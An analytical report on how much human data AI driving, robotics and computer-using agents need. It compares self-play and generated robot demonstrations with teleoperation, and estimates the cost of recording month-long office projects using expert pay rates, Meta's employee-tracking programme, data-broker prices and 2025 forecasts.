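Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving is enough. Their reward was very simple: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They first trained a small policy, τ, to imitate the human data. Then they trained the main policy, π, by self-play, with a penalty for differing from τ:

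total loss = self-play loss + λ · D(τ, π)

D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the situations that π reaches, and λ is the weight on this difference. The imitation policy drives much worse than the final one, but it only has to indicate what a person would probably do.

Thirty minutes of human driving is about 200 recorded nine-second scenes. It would cost $77 at the estimated $154 per usable hour of Waymo's driving. The policy also had about 63 years of simulated practice, and its training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The researchers compared it with SMART, an imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings, about 2,500 times as much human driving. They tested all the policies in 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

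| Training method | Human driving | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with human data | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human data | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
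| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The human data mainly changed how the policy behaved around other people. Without it, the policy rushed, finishing a scene in an average of 3.8 seconds instead of 6.4. The human data also made collisions less severe, cutting the share of at-fault collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles an hour from 23% to 2%.

In the same scenes, human data barely changed how often the policy reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road. The rate was 96.7% without human data and 96.8% with 30 minutes of it, because the policy collided less but left the road more often. A score for how closely its driving resembled people's rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data. More data did not improve the score, which stayed below SMART's 0.755.

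The 30 minutes include only the driving that the policy imitated. The simulator's roads, starting positions and destinations also came from Waymo's recordings, so the method needed far more than 30 minutes of data from real streets.

The policy is also far from ready for those streets. It was at fault in a collision in 0.7% of scenes, which is about 70 collisions in 25 hours of driving, or one every 21 minutes. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the rate was 2.1% to 2.8%. Some of these collisions were probably unavoidable, because replayed drivers can cut in abruptly and never react to the policy's car.

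### Self-play from camera images

All of these policies receive the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly from the simulator, but a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* describes a simulator, Gigapixel, that draws what each car's camera would show in a simplified world. Vehicles and pedestrians are boxes, lane markings are thin strips, and traffic lights are small spheres. The rendering is crude, but one graphics processor can simulate 50,000 steps a second.

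Training a large camera-based model by trial and error would take too much computing power, so the researchers used self-play to train a small teacher that receives exact positions. They then trained the camera-based model with the DAgger method, using this teacher instead of a paid human expert to supply the corrections. Finally, they adapted the part of the model that processes images, using real images paired with simplified drawings.

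The resulting self-play model scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, a photorealistic driving simulator. A model of the same design trained on human driving scored 35.7, or 38.1 in its best version. But in the most extreme scenes, the self-play model scored 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the one trained on human driving. Self-play training didn't need human drivers to demonstrate steering, but a car still had to record real streets.

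The teacher may brake for a cyclist hidden behind a van, and the camera-based model then has to imitate braking that nothing in its view explains. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Pictura* by training a smaller model directly on simplified camera views, without a teacher. Over about 35 million kilometres of self-play, the model learned to slow down where something blocked its view. The team left adapting it to real images for later work.

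Practice in simulation may matter more than having copies of the policy drive the other cars. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that self-play did about as well on average as training a single car in the same simulator, even with twice as many training updates. Cornelisse and colleagues did find a benefit from self-play when the other drivers changed. Policies that had practised only among recorded drivers had at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with recorded drivers, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves.

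### What people built into the driving simulators

Each of these simulators has lanes, traffic lights, and cars that steer and brake roughly as real ones do. Engineers could build these features because street maps exist and the physics of ordinary driving is well understood. A good map can also replace some demonstrations. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a policy adapted to a new city by self-play on that city's map, with no recordings of how people drive there.

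Small errors in the simulated physics can still make a policy fail. The policies from Tartu made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently to the controls, until the researchers randomly varied the steering and acceleration during training.

At least part of the reward is also easy to define. A simulator can check within seconds whether a car has arrived, crashed or left the road, while few office projects can be checked so quickly for success. Drivers' unwritten habits are harder to put into a formula, which is why a little human data was so useful.

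Almost all the evidence comes from simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make claims about real roads until someone transfers policies trained by self-play to real cars. Self-play has made simulated driving experience extremely cheap, but there is not yet evidence that it would let a company skip Waymo's years of testing.

### Robot demonstrations from a scan or one video

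Three robotics systems from 2026 use simulation to produce demonstrations for a robot model to imitate. They are tests of whether a few minutes of human effort can replace hours of teleoperation.

Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, start with a one-minute video of the robot's workspace, which software turns into a 3D scene that a computer can draw from any angle. A person types an instruction, such as putting a block into a bowl, and a language model converts it into a goal and a test of success, choosing from conditions the researchers have already programmed. A planner calculates how the arm could reach the goal. After 50 successful plans, the software rearranges the objects, adapts the movements, and keeps the attempts that pass the test.

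*Real2Sem2Real* (Strong, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a phone scan of the objects and one video of a person doing the task. The software, R2Sem2R, tracks the objects and converts the person's grip into a gripper position. It then transfers the movement to similar objects that it has reconstructed from photographs. For example, it matches one mug's handle to another's, so a single video can produce demonstrations with many mugs and coffee machines.

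*LEGS* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates demonstrations for a humanoid robot. A person writes a plan from ready-made movements such as walking, reaching and squatting, and a simulator carries it out with the objects in different positions.

| | DREAM | R2Sem2R | LEGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time per task | 1-minute scan, plus calibration and an instruction | About 1 minute, plus 30 minutes of robot set-up | Under 15 minutes, plus a 1–2 minute video of the scene |
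| Machine time | 36 or 95 minutes, then a few seconds per demonstration | 2.5 hours for 2,000 demonstrations | About 0.5 hours for 50 demonstrations, plus scene reconstruction |
| Attempts kept | 33% | Not reported | 85–94% |
| Generated demonstrations | 1,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Teleoperated demonstrations for comparison | 100 | 150, in about two hours | 50, in about 1.5 hours |

DREAM's generated data works roughly as well as teleoperation data. When trained on generated data, the robot model π0.5 succeeded in 93% of trials with the block and 87% with two pieces of fruit, compared with 87% and 80% when trained on teleoperation data. Each comparison used 15 trials per policy, so each difference is a single trial. A smaller model also succeeded in one more block trial with generated data, but it succeeded in only one fruit trial, compared with four with teleoperation data.

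Longer tasks made DREAM's planning slower and less reliable. The planner succeeded every time with the block but only 62% of the time with the fruit, which is partly why the initial machine time rose from 36 to 95 minutes. With this time included, generating demonstrations became faster than teleoperation after 73 demonstrations for the block and 168 for the fruit.

R2Sem2R matched or beat teleoperation on all four tasks, with two robot arms. On one arm, it placed a mug on a coffee machine in 90% of 50 trials, compared with 62% for teleoperation. Much of the benefit came from having many objects. When Strong and colleagues generated the same number of demonstrations with only the original objects, success was 26 to 54 percentage points lower across the tasks. R2Sem2R needed about 1,320 generated demonstrations to match 150 teleoperated ones on the mug task, so each generated demonstration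 was much less useful, but it took almost no human time.

LEGS had the largest lead. Across three tasks and three robot models, policies trained on its data succeeded in 60 of 90 trials, compared with 22 for policies trained on teleoperation data. With 50 generated demonstrations per task, the LEGS policies still succeeded in 50 trials. In the hardest task, the robot had to pick up an orange, turn, walk to a low table, squat and put the orange on a plate. The LEGS policies succeeded in 13 of 30 trials of this task, while the teleoperation policies never succeeded. The operator was not an expert, however, so better demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

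The savings on a single task are small. Two hours of paid teleoperation cost about $20 to $96 at the hourly rates estimated earlier, before checking and labelling. None of these comparisons includes the cost of building the software. Generation makes more sense when a company needs the same task in many places. Once LEGS has recorded a set of movements, it can redraw 50 demonstrations with a different table or different objects in about six minutes of machine time. An operator would need at least another hour and a half to record them again.

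### Why contact is harder to simulate than traffic

Cars are supposed to avoid collisions, so a driving simulator can ignore most of the physics of contact. Yin and colleagues' simulator stops a car that collides, without calculating how the metal bends. Friction between tyre and road seldom matters either. In the Tartu simulator, a car can brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, while even the slipperiest simulated tyres would allow about 7. Friction therefore doesn't limit braking in a straight line, though it does affect cars that take curves too fast.

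A robot has to touch things to do its job, and a small error can change the outcome completely. Suppose two fingers squeeze the sides of a mug with force F each. The mug stays in the gripper only if

2μF ≥ mg

where μ is the coefficient of friction, m is the mug's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 300-gram mug needs a squeeze of about 2.9 newtons if μ is 0.5, but 4.9 newtons if μ is 0.3. A policy that learned to squeeze with 4 newtons in a simulator that assumes 0.5 would drop a real mug with a μ of 0.3. Soft objects are harder still. Six numbers describe the position and rotation of a mug, but a towel can bend at every point, and each fold creates new contacts.

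The robot systems partly avoid the problem. R2Sem2R's main simulator moves the mug with the gripper and leaves out contact between them. When Strong and colleagues used a simulator that calculates contact, success on the coffee-machine task fell from 90% to 62%. The second simulator also drew less realistic images, and the policy depended on a camera, so the drop doesn't show that realistic contact is harmful. LEGS simulates contact, but only for picking up and putting down objects. Kim and colleagues say that inserting one part into another would require force control.

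DREAM and R2Sem2R work only with rigid objects, and the softest object in LEGS's tests was a piece of fruit. None of them generated demonstrations of folding a towel, closing a cardboard box or threading a cable, so people still have to demonstrate tasks like these or correct a robot while it practises them.

The three systems also depended on earlier human data, because their main results came from fine-tuning pretrained robot models. LEGS, for instance, used a version of π0.5 that had already been trained on DROID, the dataset that 50 people spent a year recording. Simulation replaced the extra hours of teleoperation for each new task, but the researchers did not test whether it could replace the recordings used to pretrain the models.

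## What recording month-long projects would cost at these rates

The price of an hour of behaviour in the earlier cases ranges from a hundredth of a cent, for simulated driving, to $264, for teleoperation at American wages. The cases also differ in how long each example lasts and who paid for it.

| Case | Hours | Time taken | Cost per usable hour | Typical example | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
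| DROID | 350 | 12 months | Not reported | 17 seconds | 13 institutions |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | Not reported | $52 | 30 seconds | AgiBot, with a rent-free building |
| Generalist's grippers and wearables | Over 500,000 | Under 2.5 years | $12–31 | Seconds to minutes | Generalist |
| Head-camera video for GR00T 2 | 403,000 | Not reported | $15–45 | About 8 seconds in a similar collection | NVIDIA |
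| Waymo's scaling study | 447,000 | Up to 16 years | $154 | 30 seconds | Waymo |
| Tesla's 2021 dataset | 2,800 | About 4 months | No drivers' wages | 10 seconds | Customers for the driving, Tesla for labelling and storage |
| Ambi's package sorters | 193,000 | 4 years | No operators' wages | 7 seconds | Customers |
| GIGAFLOW | 83 million, simulated | Under 10 days | $0.0001 | Not comparable | The developers |

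The costs for AgiBot, Generalist and Waymo are estimates that depend on assumed wages, while the cost for head-camera video is a market price. Nearly all the examples last less than a minute. A project that takes one person four 40-hour weeks involves 160 hours of work, the combined length of 19,200 of Waymo's 30-second segments.

### One person's month

Suppose a developer commissions such a project and pays $100 for each hour of work, including supervision and equipment. If half of the hours are usable, and leaving out processing for now, the cost of one record is

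160 × $100 / 0.5 = $32,000

and 10,000 records cost $320 million. Each usable hour costs $200, which is more than the estimate for a Waymo driver and less than the one for an American teleoperator. The developer saves the cost of a robot or a car but has to pay for scarcer skills.

Nobody could follow a project record with every other hour missing, so in practice the developer would pay for two whole projects to get one usable record. If only 34% of records were usable, as in the first section's invented example, each usable record would cost about $47,000.

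Suppliers' figures for usable data may be too optimistic. 易 found that sellers of robot data work with three totals: the hours people record, the hours the platform accepts, and the hours the customer accepts. A customer can return recordings that passed the first check, after the supplier has paid for the labour and processing. A buyer of project records would therefore do better to pay for accepted records than for hours worked.

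Checking the project records should add less to the price than checking does in robotics. In a project called Stagecraft, OpenAI pays freelancers to write realistic work tasks. Handshake AI, which recruits them, reviews each submission twice before OpenAI reviews it once more, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). If three reviewers each spent a full day on a project record at $100 an hour, they would add $2,400, or 7.5%, to the price. Labelling every step, as AgiBot does, would cost far more.

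### What experts earn for training AI

The closest thing to a market price for this work comes from *Remote Digital Workflow Specialist $65/hr* (2026), a job listing from Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor offered $65 an hour to people who would record their screens while doing set tasks, explain each step aloud, and draw boxes around buttons and menus in screenshots.

The developer pays more than the worker receives. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts contractors' pay at 60% to 70% of Mercor's revenue, with the rest covering its costs and profit. At the middle of that range, $65 in pay costs the client

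$65 / 0.65 = $100

so the assumption of $100 an hour matches this listing.

Many experts earn more. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, reported that Mercor's average rate was $86 an hour and that listings ranged from $10 for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts. In a *Financial Times* profile, Staton gave an average of $95 and a maximum of $375 for radiologists. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), Bloomberg found recruiters in October advertising $400 for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a condensed matter physicist and up to $120 for a software engineer.

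The next table shows what records would cost at these rates, with the same markup and half the hours usable.

| Worker | Pay per hour | Developer's cost per hour | One record | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen recorder | $65 | $100 | $32,000 | $320 million |
| Average Mercor expert | $86 | $132 | $42,000 | $423 million |
| Software engineer | $120 | $185 | $59,000 | $591 million |
| Physicist | $170 | $262 | $84,000 | $837 million |
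| Attorney | $400 | $615 | $197,000 | $2.0 billion |

A month of steady work might cost less per hour than these rates, which are mostly for short assignments. Angelo describes Mercor's contractors using detailed rubrics to grade an AI system's attempts at small tasks, such as writing a financial memo. They choose their own hours, and some work only ten a week. But a professional with a full-time job would have to quit or take unpaid leave to spend a month on a commissioned project, and might want extra pay for that.

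### Teams and incomplete records

Many month-long projects involve several people. At $100 an hour, and with everyone working full-time, the cost of one record depends on team size and the share of records that are usable:

| Usable share | One person | Three people | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $64,000 | $192,000 | $320,000 |
| 50% | $32,000 | $96,000 | $160,000 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $53,000 | $89,000 |

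A team would probably have a lower usable share than a single worker, because there are more recordings that can go wrong. In the worst case, each person's recording has an independent 50% chance of a serious fault, and a single fault ruins the record for the whole team. Only 0.5^5, or about 3%, of five-person records would then survive, and each would cost

5 × 160 × $100 / 0.03125 = $2.56 million

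A developer would surely keep some incomplete records instead of paying that much. If a designer's screen recording failed for a week, teammates' messages and files would still show most of what the team did. But gaps do the most damage when people are making decisions, because the record may show the team abandoning a plan without showing the conversation that led to it.

### Recording work that employers already pay for

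An employer can record projects that its staff would have carried out anyway and pay them only a supplement. At $10 an hour, with half the hours usable, a record costs

160 × $10 / 0.5 = $3,200

and 10,000 cost $32 million. At the garment-factory seamstress's supplement of about $1.50 an hour, a record would cost just $480. Office workers may want considerably more than she does, because a recording of their screens can reveal private messages and bank details.

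Someone also has to remove such material before training. If a reviewer paid $100 an hour needs one hour for each of the 20 working days, checking adds $2,000 per record. When the wages for the recorded work add no cost, this raises the price from $3,200 to $5,200.

Meta tried this kind of recording on its own staff. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports that the company told US employees that new software would log their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and sometimes take snapshots of their screens. Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews. These logs would supply much of what a project record needs, including the order of people's actions.

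Meta's stated aim was more modest. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes an internal announcement that models still lacked basic computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A model can learn those skills from a few seconds of recording.

Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them. In June, Meta let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that staff across the company could read the collected data, including private conversations. Meta had paused the programme by 23 June (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking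 program over data-security fears*), and it was still suspended in September. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings.

The company has indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned. That would be fairer to employees but would make complete team records rarer. If each employee independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, all five members of a five-person team would agree only about 33% of the time.

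### Buying finished work

Some developers buy the products of past work instead of recording new work. OpenAI and Handshake AI have asked contractors to upload files from current or previous jobs, such as code and presentations, along with the original request for each. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI also gave contractors a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for removing confidential information. A request and a finished file don't show the steps the worker took to produce the file.

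The Stagecraft project takes a similar approach to work that nobody has done yet. Freelancers invent a person in a given job, set that person's goals, and describe what the work should produce. There are about 3,000 to 4,000 of these freelancers, according to Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, and they come from hundreds of occupations, from soil science to commercial flying. OpenAI pays them at least $50 an hour to write realistic assignments, which cost much less than records of people completing them.

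Whole company archives come closer to project records. According to a WIRED investigation summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), brokers offer companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal documents, emails, Slack messages and tickets (logged requests and tasks). Some brokers also ask for call transcripts.

Suppose an archive covers five years of work by 50 people, or 3,000 person-months. At those fees, a month of one person's work would cost

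$350,000 / 3,000 ≈ $117

to

$1,800,000 / 3,000 = $600

which is much less than $3,200. The archive also contains projects that lasted far longer than a month. But it shows only what people wrote down, and a developer would have to work out which messages and files belong to which project.

Companies that are closing down have good reason to sell their records. Forbes' *AI's New Training Data* (2026) reports that cielo24, a captioning company, received "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for 13 years of messages, task tickets and files when it closed. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, arranged the sale. Its chief executive told Forbes that it had handled nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered over $1 million for founders, according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*. That averages little more than $10,000 a deal, so most archives probably sell for far less than cielo24's. Futurism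 also questions whether the records of failed companies are the best way to teach an AI to succeed in business.

### Why a count of hours misleads

Baniodeh and colleagues made 541 million training examples from Waymo's 447,000 hours. The same number of hours would hold only about

447,000 / 160 ≈ 2,800

projects. Even counted by separate trips, Waymo had nearly 6 million, or more than 2,000 for each of those projects. The $320 million purchase would contain 1.6 million usable hours, over three times as many as Waymo's study, and still only 10,000 projects.

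Whether 10,000 project records is a small dataset depends on what the developer hopes to teach. The dataset is large if the agent lacks the skills to make a project's many short decisions, such as whether to test a piece of code now or ask a colleague first. At one action a minute, the records contain 96 million actions to learn from, and lessons from one project, such as how to check a spreadsheet for errors, can help with others.

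The actions within a project are not independent, however, because a month spent on one client's accounts gives thousands of actions involving the same files and people. Lin and colleagues found that robot policies gained little from more than about 50 demonstrations per room. Developers may similarly find that recording the last week of one project improves a model less than recording the first day of another.

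Planning is harder to learn from so few records, because each one shows only one plan succeeding or failing. Suppose that projects succeed 60% of the time when the team builds a rough version first, and 50% of the time when it designs everything in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

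projects of each type, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With 0.6 and 0.5, n is about 384. The comparison needs 768 records, which would cost nearly $25 million, and answers only one question about planning.

A model can learn about plans more efficiently than this calculation implies. Records may contain reasons as well as results. If a manager writes that a project is late because nobody tested the design with users, a model can learn from that one record what it would otherwise need hundreds to learn. Teams also reach milestones, so a four-week project might give four useful results instead of one.

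The number of examples can also be a poor guide to how well a trained agent performs. In *daVinci-Agency*, a model trained on 239 attempts at chains of programming changes scored over 148% higher than one trained on 66,000 other samples. Some of that gain may come from the study's strict filtering of attempts.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* proposes that training examples have a best length, because short ones omit the later effects of early actions and very long ones make what the model learns less reliable. If this also applies to month-long projects, a developer might divide each record into working days and attach to each day a summary of the earlier work. The 10,000 records would then provide 200,000 day-long examples, although the summaries could leave out details that matter later.

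A developer should budget by the number of projects. It can record short decisions much more cheaply in sessions of an hour or a day, which need not come from the same project. The only reason to pay for 160 connected hours is to learn how early work affects later work, and 10,000 recorded projects provide only 10,000 examples of that over a full month.

### A month for every correction

Developers can record projects in parallel, so collecting 10,000 records need not take much longer than collecting one if enough people are available. If half of the records are usable, getting 10,000 usable ones requires 20,000 people working full-time for a month, or 3.2 million paid hours.

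Mercor has more than enough contractors, but together they work only about as many hours as 7,000 to 8,000 full-time workers. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which covers about 300,000 hours a week at an average of $86 to $95 an hour. If they all gave up their other assignments and kept the same hours, recording the projects would take ten or eleven weeks. Sacra reports that single projects at Mercor can involve more than 5,000 contractors. A group of 5,000 working full-time would take 16 weeks.

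Mistakes in the instructions take longer to correct when the projects are month-long, because a test batch takes a month however many people take part. AgiBot could use small test batches to correct its operators' instructions, since one of its robots can record 100 half-minute episodes in under three and a half hours, even if only a quarter of its time is usable.

Tesla needed seven rounds of data collection for one release. If each round of recording month-long projects took four weeks, plus two weeks for review and training, seven rounds would take 42 weeks. By comparison, the amount of human video used for NVIDIA's robot models grew about twentyfold in seven months.

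A developer can avoid some of the delay by checking records as they come in. They will notice on the first day if a recorder misses keystrokes or a worker never explains a decision. Other problems appear only near the end. For example, the instructions might not tell people to record the client's final feedback, which would leave every project without a clear result.

Starting a new group each week shortens the wait but puts more money at risk. Suppose 100 people start each week, and the developer discovers a serious mistake when the first group finishes. Three later groups will already have worked 120, 80 and 40 hours per person. If the mistake ruins everything, the loss is

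100 × (160 + 120 + 80 + 40) × $100 = $4 million

compared with $1.6 million if the developer had waited for the first group. Either loss is small next to the $320 million at stake if all 20,000 people start at once with bad instructions. The developer therefore has a strong reason to accept at least one month of delay.

Archives of past work avoid this wait because the work is already done, but the buyer can't improve the instructions. If nobody at a company wrote down why they dropped a plan, a later round of collection can't recover the reason.

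### How the totals compare with what developers spend

Leading developers already spend enough on human expertise to afford a large set of project records. Mercor pays its contractors $4 million a day. If that is 60% to 70% of its revenue, its clients pay it about $5.7 million to $6.7 million a day, or $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion a year. The $320 million purchase equals seven or eight weeks of that spending, and the $32 million by-product version equals about five days.

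TechSpot reports that leaders at Anthropic have discussed spending up to $1 billion on training infrastructure for agents. The base purchase would cost about a third of that, or about 7% of Tesla's capital investment in the third quarter of 2026.

In emails to companies, the brokers cite more than $45 billion in laboratory spending on private data. That is around 20 times what Mercor's clients pay in a year, and the brokers have an interest in making demand look high. If the figure is right, $320 million would be less than 1% of it.

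Most smaller organisations could not afford the same purchase. It would use more than half of the roughly $600 million that Generalist raised in its two 2026 funding rounds. *daVinci-Agency* describes human-made records of long tasks as too expensive to produce at scale, which is certainly true for a university laboratory. Even 239 records, the number of attempts in that study, would cost $7.6 million at $32,000 each.

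Large developers would also reach the limits of their budgets if they wanted to record teams of well-paid specialists. Recording 10,000 projects, each done by five software engineers, would cost nearly $3 billion, which is more than Mercor's clients pay it in a year.

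## Whether driving and robotics predict how agents will get their data

A leading AI company could afford 10,000 records of month-long projects, but it may find a cheaper way to train agents, as robotics and driving companies did for their models. In 2025, people who had worked on agents or self-driving cars disagreed about how much data agents would need and how soon they would become reliable.

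### The 2025 forecasts

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, were the most confident. Douglas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work with enough of the right data, even if research stalled. Bricken expected this to happen even if people had to teach a model every task separately, and Douglas thought the salaries at stake would easily justify the cost. Douglas considered a "drop-in white collar worker" very likely within two years and almost certain within five.

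Douglas also argued that robots were behind because they had nothing like GitHub, a website where programmers publish code and its revisions. If someone had motion-capture recordings of a reasonable share of the population going about their daily lives, he said, robotics would be advancing as fast as software engineering.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, was more doubtful. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he pointed out that developers have no large dataset of people working on computers to pretrain on. Long tasks also slow training, because an agent must work for a long time before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. His main objection was that models don't learn from feedback on the job as new employees do. Patel bet on 2028 for an agent that could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing receipts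 and emailing people for invoices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the bet in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, agreed that nobody had solved this kind of learning but left open how much agents could do without it.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, saw that work as a warning. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, he recalled a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car in about 2014, six years before Waymo opened a driverless service to the public. He called the progress after such a demonstration a "march of nines", in which each step, from 90% reliability to 99%, then to 99.9%, and so on, takes about the same amount of work.

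Mechanize, a start-up, proposed to build practice environments instead of collecting recordings. Its launch statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *You Better Mechanize*, describes simulations of real work where agents train by reinforcement learning. Patel and Douglas invested in the company. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, co-founder Ege Erdil estimated that automating everything people can do remotely would take about 30 years. Co-founder Tamay Besiroglu's estimate was about five years, or 20%, shorter.

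By the end of 2025 many companies were building such environments, for example to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, took this as a sign that human-like learners were not close, because nobody would need to teach such learners these skills one at a time.

### Why driving took so long

Waymo's history seems discouraging for agents. The models in its scaling study predict only 11 seconds of driving, and the project still took 11 years to launch a public driverless service. Robots have also succeeded mostly at short tasks. If the data needed grew in proportion to task length, agents would need an impossible amount. A 167-hour month is about 38,000 times as long as one of Waymo's 16-second training examples. The study used 447,000 hours of data, so month-long tasks would require about 17 billion hours.

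No driving study supports such a simple rule. Karpathy blames Waymo's delay on the consequences of failure, which make a product much harder to build than a demo. A shortage of recordings does not explain the delay.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) shows how slowly driving has improved. For Tesla's FSD, METR counted an hour of driving without the owner taking over as success at an hour-long task. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, once every m minutes on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is

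e^(−t/m)

which is 50% when t = m ln 2, or about 0.69m. A car that needs help every 100 minutes would therefore have a 50% time horizon of 69 minutes. METR found that Tesla's horizon had doubled about every 20 months, while horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months.

Tesla did not progress quickly by this measure despite its huge supply of by-product data, but the comparison is rough. METR's figures came from surveys and drivers' apps, and owners may turn FSD on only where they trust it. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead, but Waymo does not publish the data needed to check.

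Karpathy estimated that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. METR's figures imply a slower pace, about five and a half years per nine, because a tenfold drop in failures takes 3.3 doublings. Agents may do better. METR relates an agent's horizon to its odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ln(odds) = β × log₂(h / t)

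Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon and t is the length of the task. On METR's software tasks β averaged about 0.6, so each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. Going from 90% to 99% success multiplies the odds by 11, which takes about four doublings. Faisal reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, so each additional nine of reliability would take about 14 months. An agent that now completes half of its week-long tasks would need about 28 months to complete 99% of them.

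Nobody has tested this formula at such high success rates. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Driving is therefore a useful warning about how long reliability takes to achieve and prove, but a much weaker guide to how long it takes to collect demonstrations.

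### How quickly cheaper data arrived

Robotics is a more encouraging precedent. Within four years of RT-1, companies had moved from recording data on robots to using hand-held grippers and head cameras, which let them collect far more data at a lower cost per hour.

Self-driving developers took longer to find alternatives. Google started its project in 2009, and by 2019 Tesla was using its customers' cars to test and train new networks. Driving policies trained entirely by self-play did not beat the best specialised systems, even in simulation, until 2025.

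In robotics, pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for each new task. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data per task. If agents follow the same pattern, a developer might need just a few project records from each profession, mainly to show a capable model how its members organise their work.

But the cheaper sources in robotics produced more recordings without making them longer. A worker who folds shirts with a gripper still produces clips of a few minutes, however many hours the company buys. The precedent therefore suggests that developers will soon stop paying full price for recordings of short computer tasks, but it doesn't show that they will find a cheap substitute for a record of a month's connected work.

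### How computer work differs

Computer work is easier to record than physical work. A computer can log every click exactly, whereas software has to estimate a seamstress's finger movements from video. A click also means much the same thing on every computer, while robotics labs had to convert each other's data because their robot arms differed. These advantages should make collection faster, although Meta's experience suggests that employees' consent is harder to obtain than the data. A log also leaves out the worker's reasons, much as video leaves out the force of a grip, so developers may still need to pay people to explain their decisions.

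Agents also have the advantage of starting from language models. Patel suggested to Karpathy that self-driving teams had spent much of their time on perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Moving an agent into a new kind of work might then be like taking a finished self-driving system to a new city. Karpathy was not sure how much agents gain from starting with these models, which still make mistakes and have many gaps.

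The advantage probably depends on how much of a job people have written down. In early 2025, METR found that the tasks agents could complete on websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter than those they could complete in software and reasoning, a lag of about two years. This fits Patel's point that developers lack recordings of people using screens. But poor mouse control may also have been responsible. In one benchmark, inaccurate clicks appeared in more than 75% of the failures that its creators examined, even when the agent's plan was sound. A developer can fix that with short recordings, which Meta was trying to collect.

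Many mistakes on a computer, unlike car crashes, can be undone. A programmer can restore yesterday's code, for example. Companies can therefore sell agents before they are fully reliable, as Ambi does with robots that sometimes drop packages, and collect data from customers earlier than Waymo could. Karpathy warned that this is less true of important software, where a mistake could expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. Such mistakes could also come quickly. Patel said human drivers make a mistake about once every seven years, but a thousand copies of an agent running day and night would do seven years of full-time work in 14 hours.

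Experts cost more than shirt folders, and a developer can't save money by hiring untrained workers instead. This also slows collection, but it doesn't refute Douglas's economic argument. Mechanize estimated American wages at around $18 trillion a year. Buying 10,000 project records for each of 500 occupations, at $32,000 per record, would cost $160 billion, or less than 1% of a year's wages. But that is about 70 times what Mercor's clients pay it in a year, so a developer is unlikely to buy records for every occupation before finding out whether the first few thousand help.

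Delayed feedback is a more serious problem. DROID's collectors could see within seconds whether an attempt had worked, but an agent might follow a bad plan for three weeks before anyone notices. Douglas sees an advantage in long tasks because their final results can be easier to judge, such as whether a website works and whether people like it. Bricken added that once models have the basic skills, they could practise the hard parts of a long task separately, as people do.

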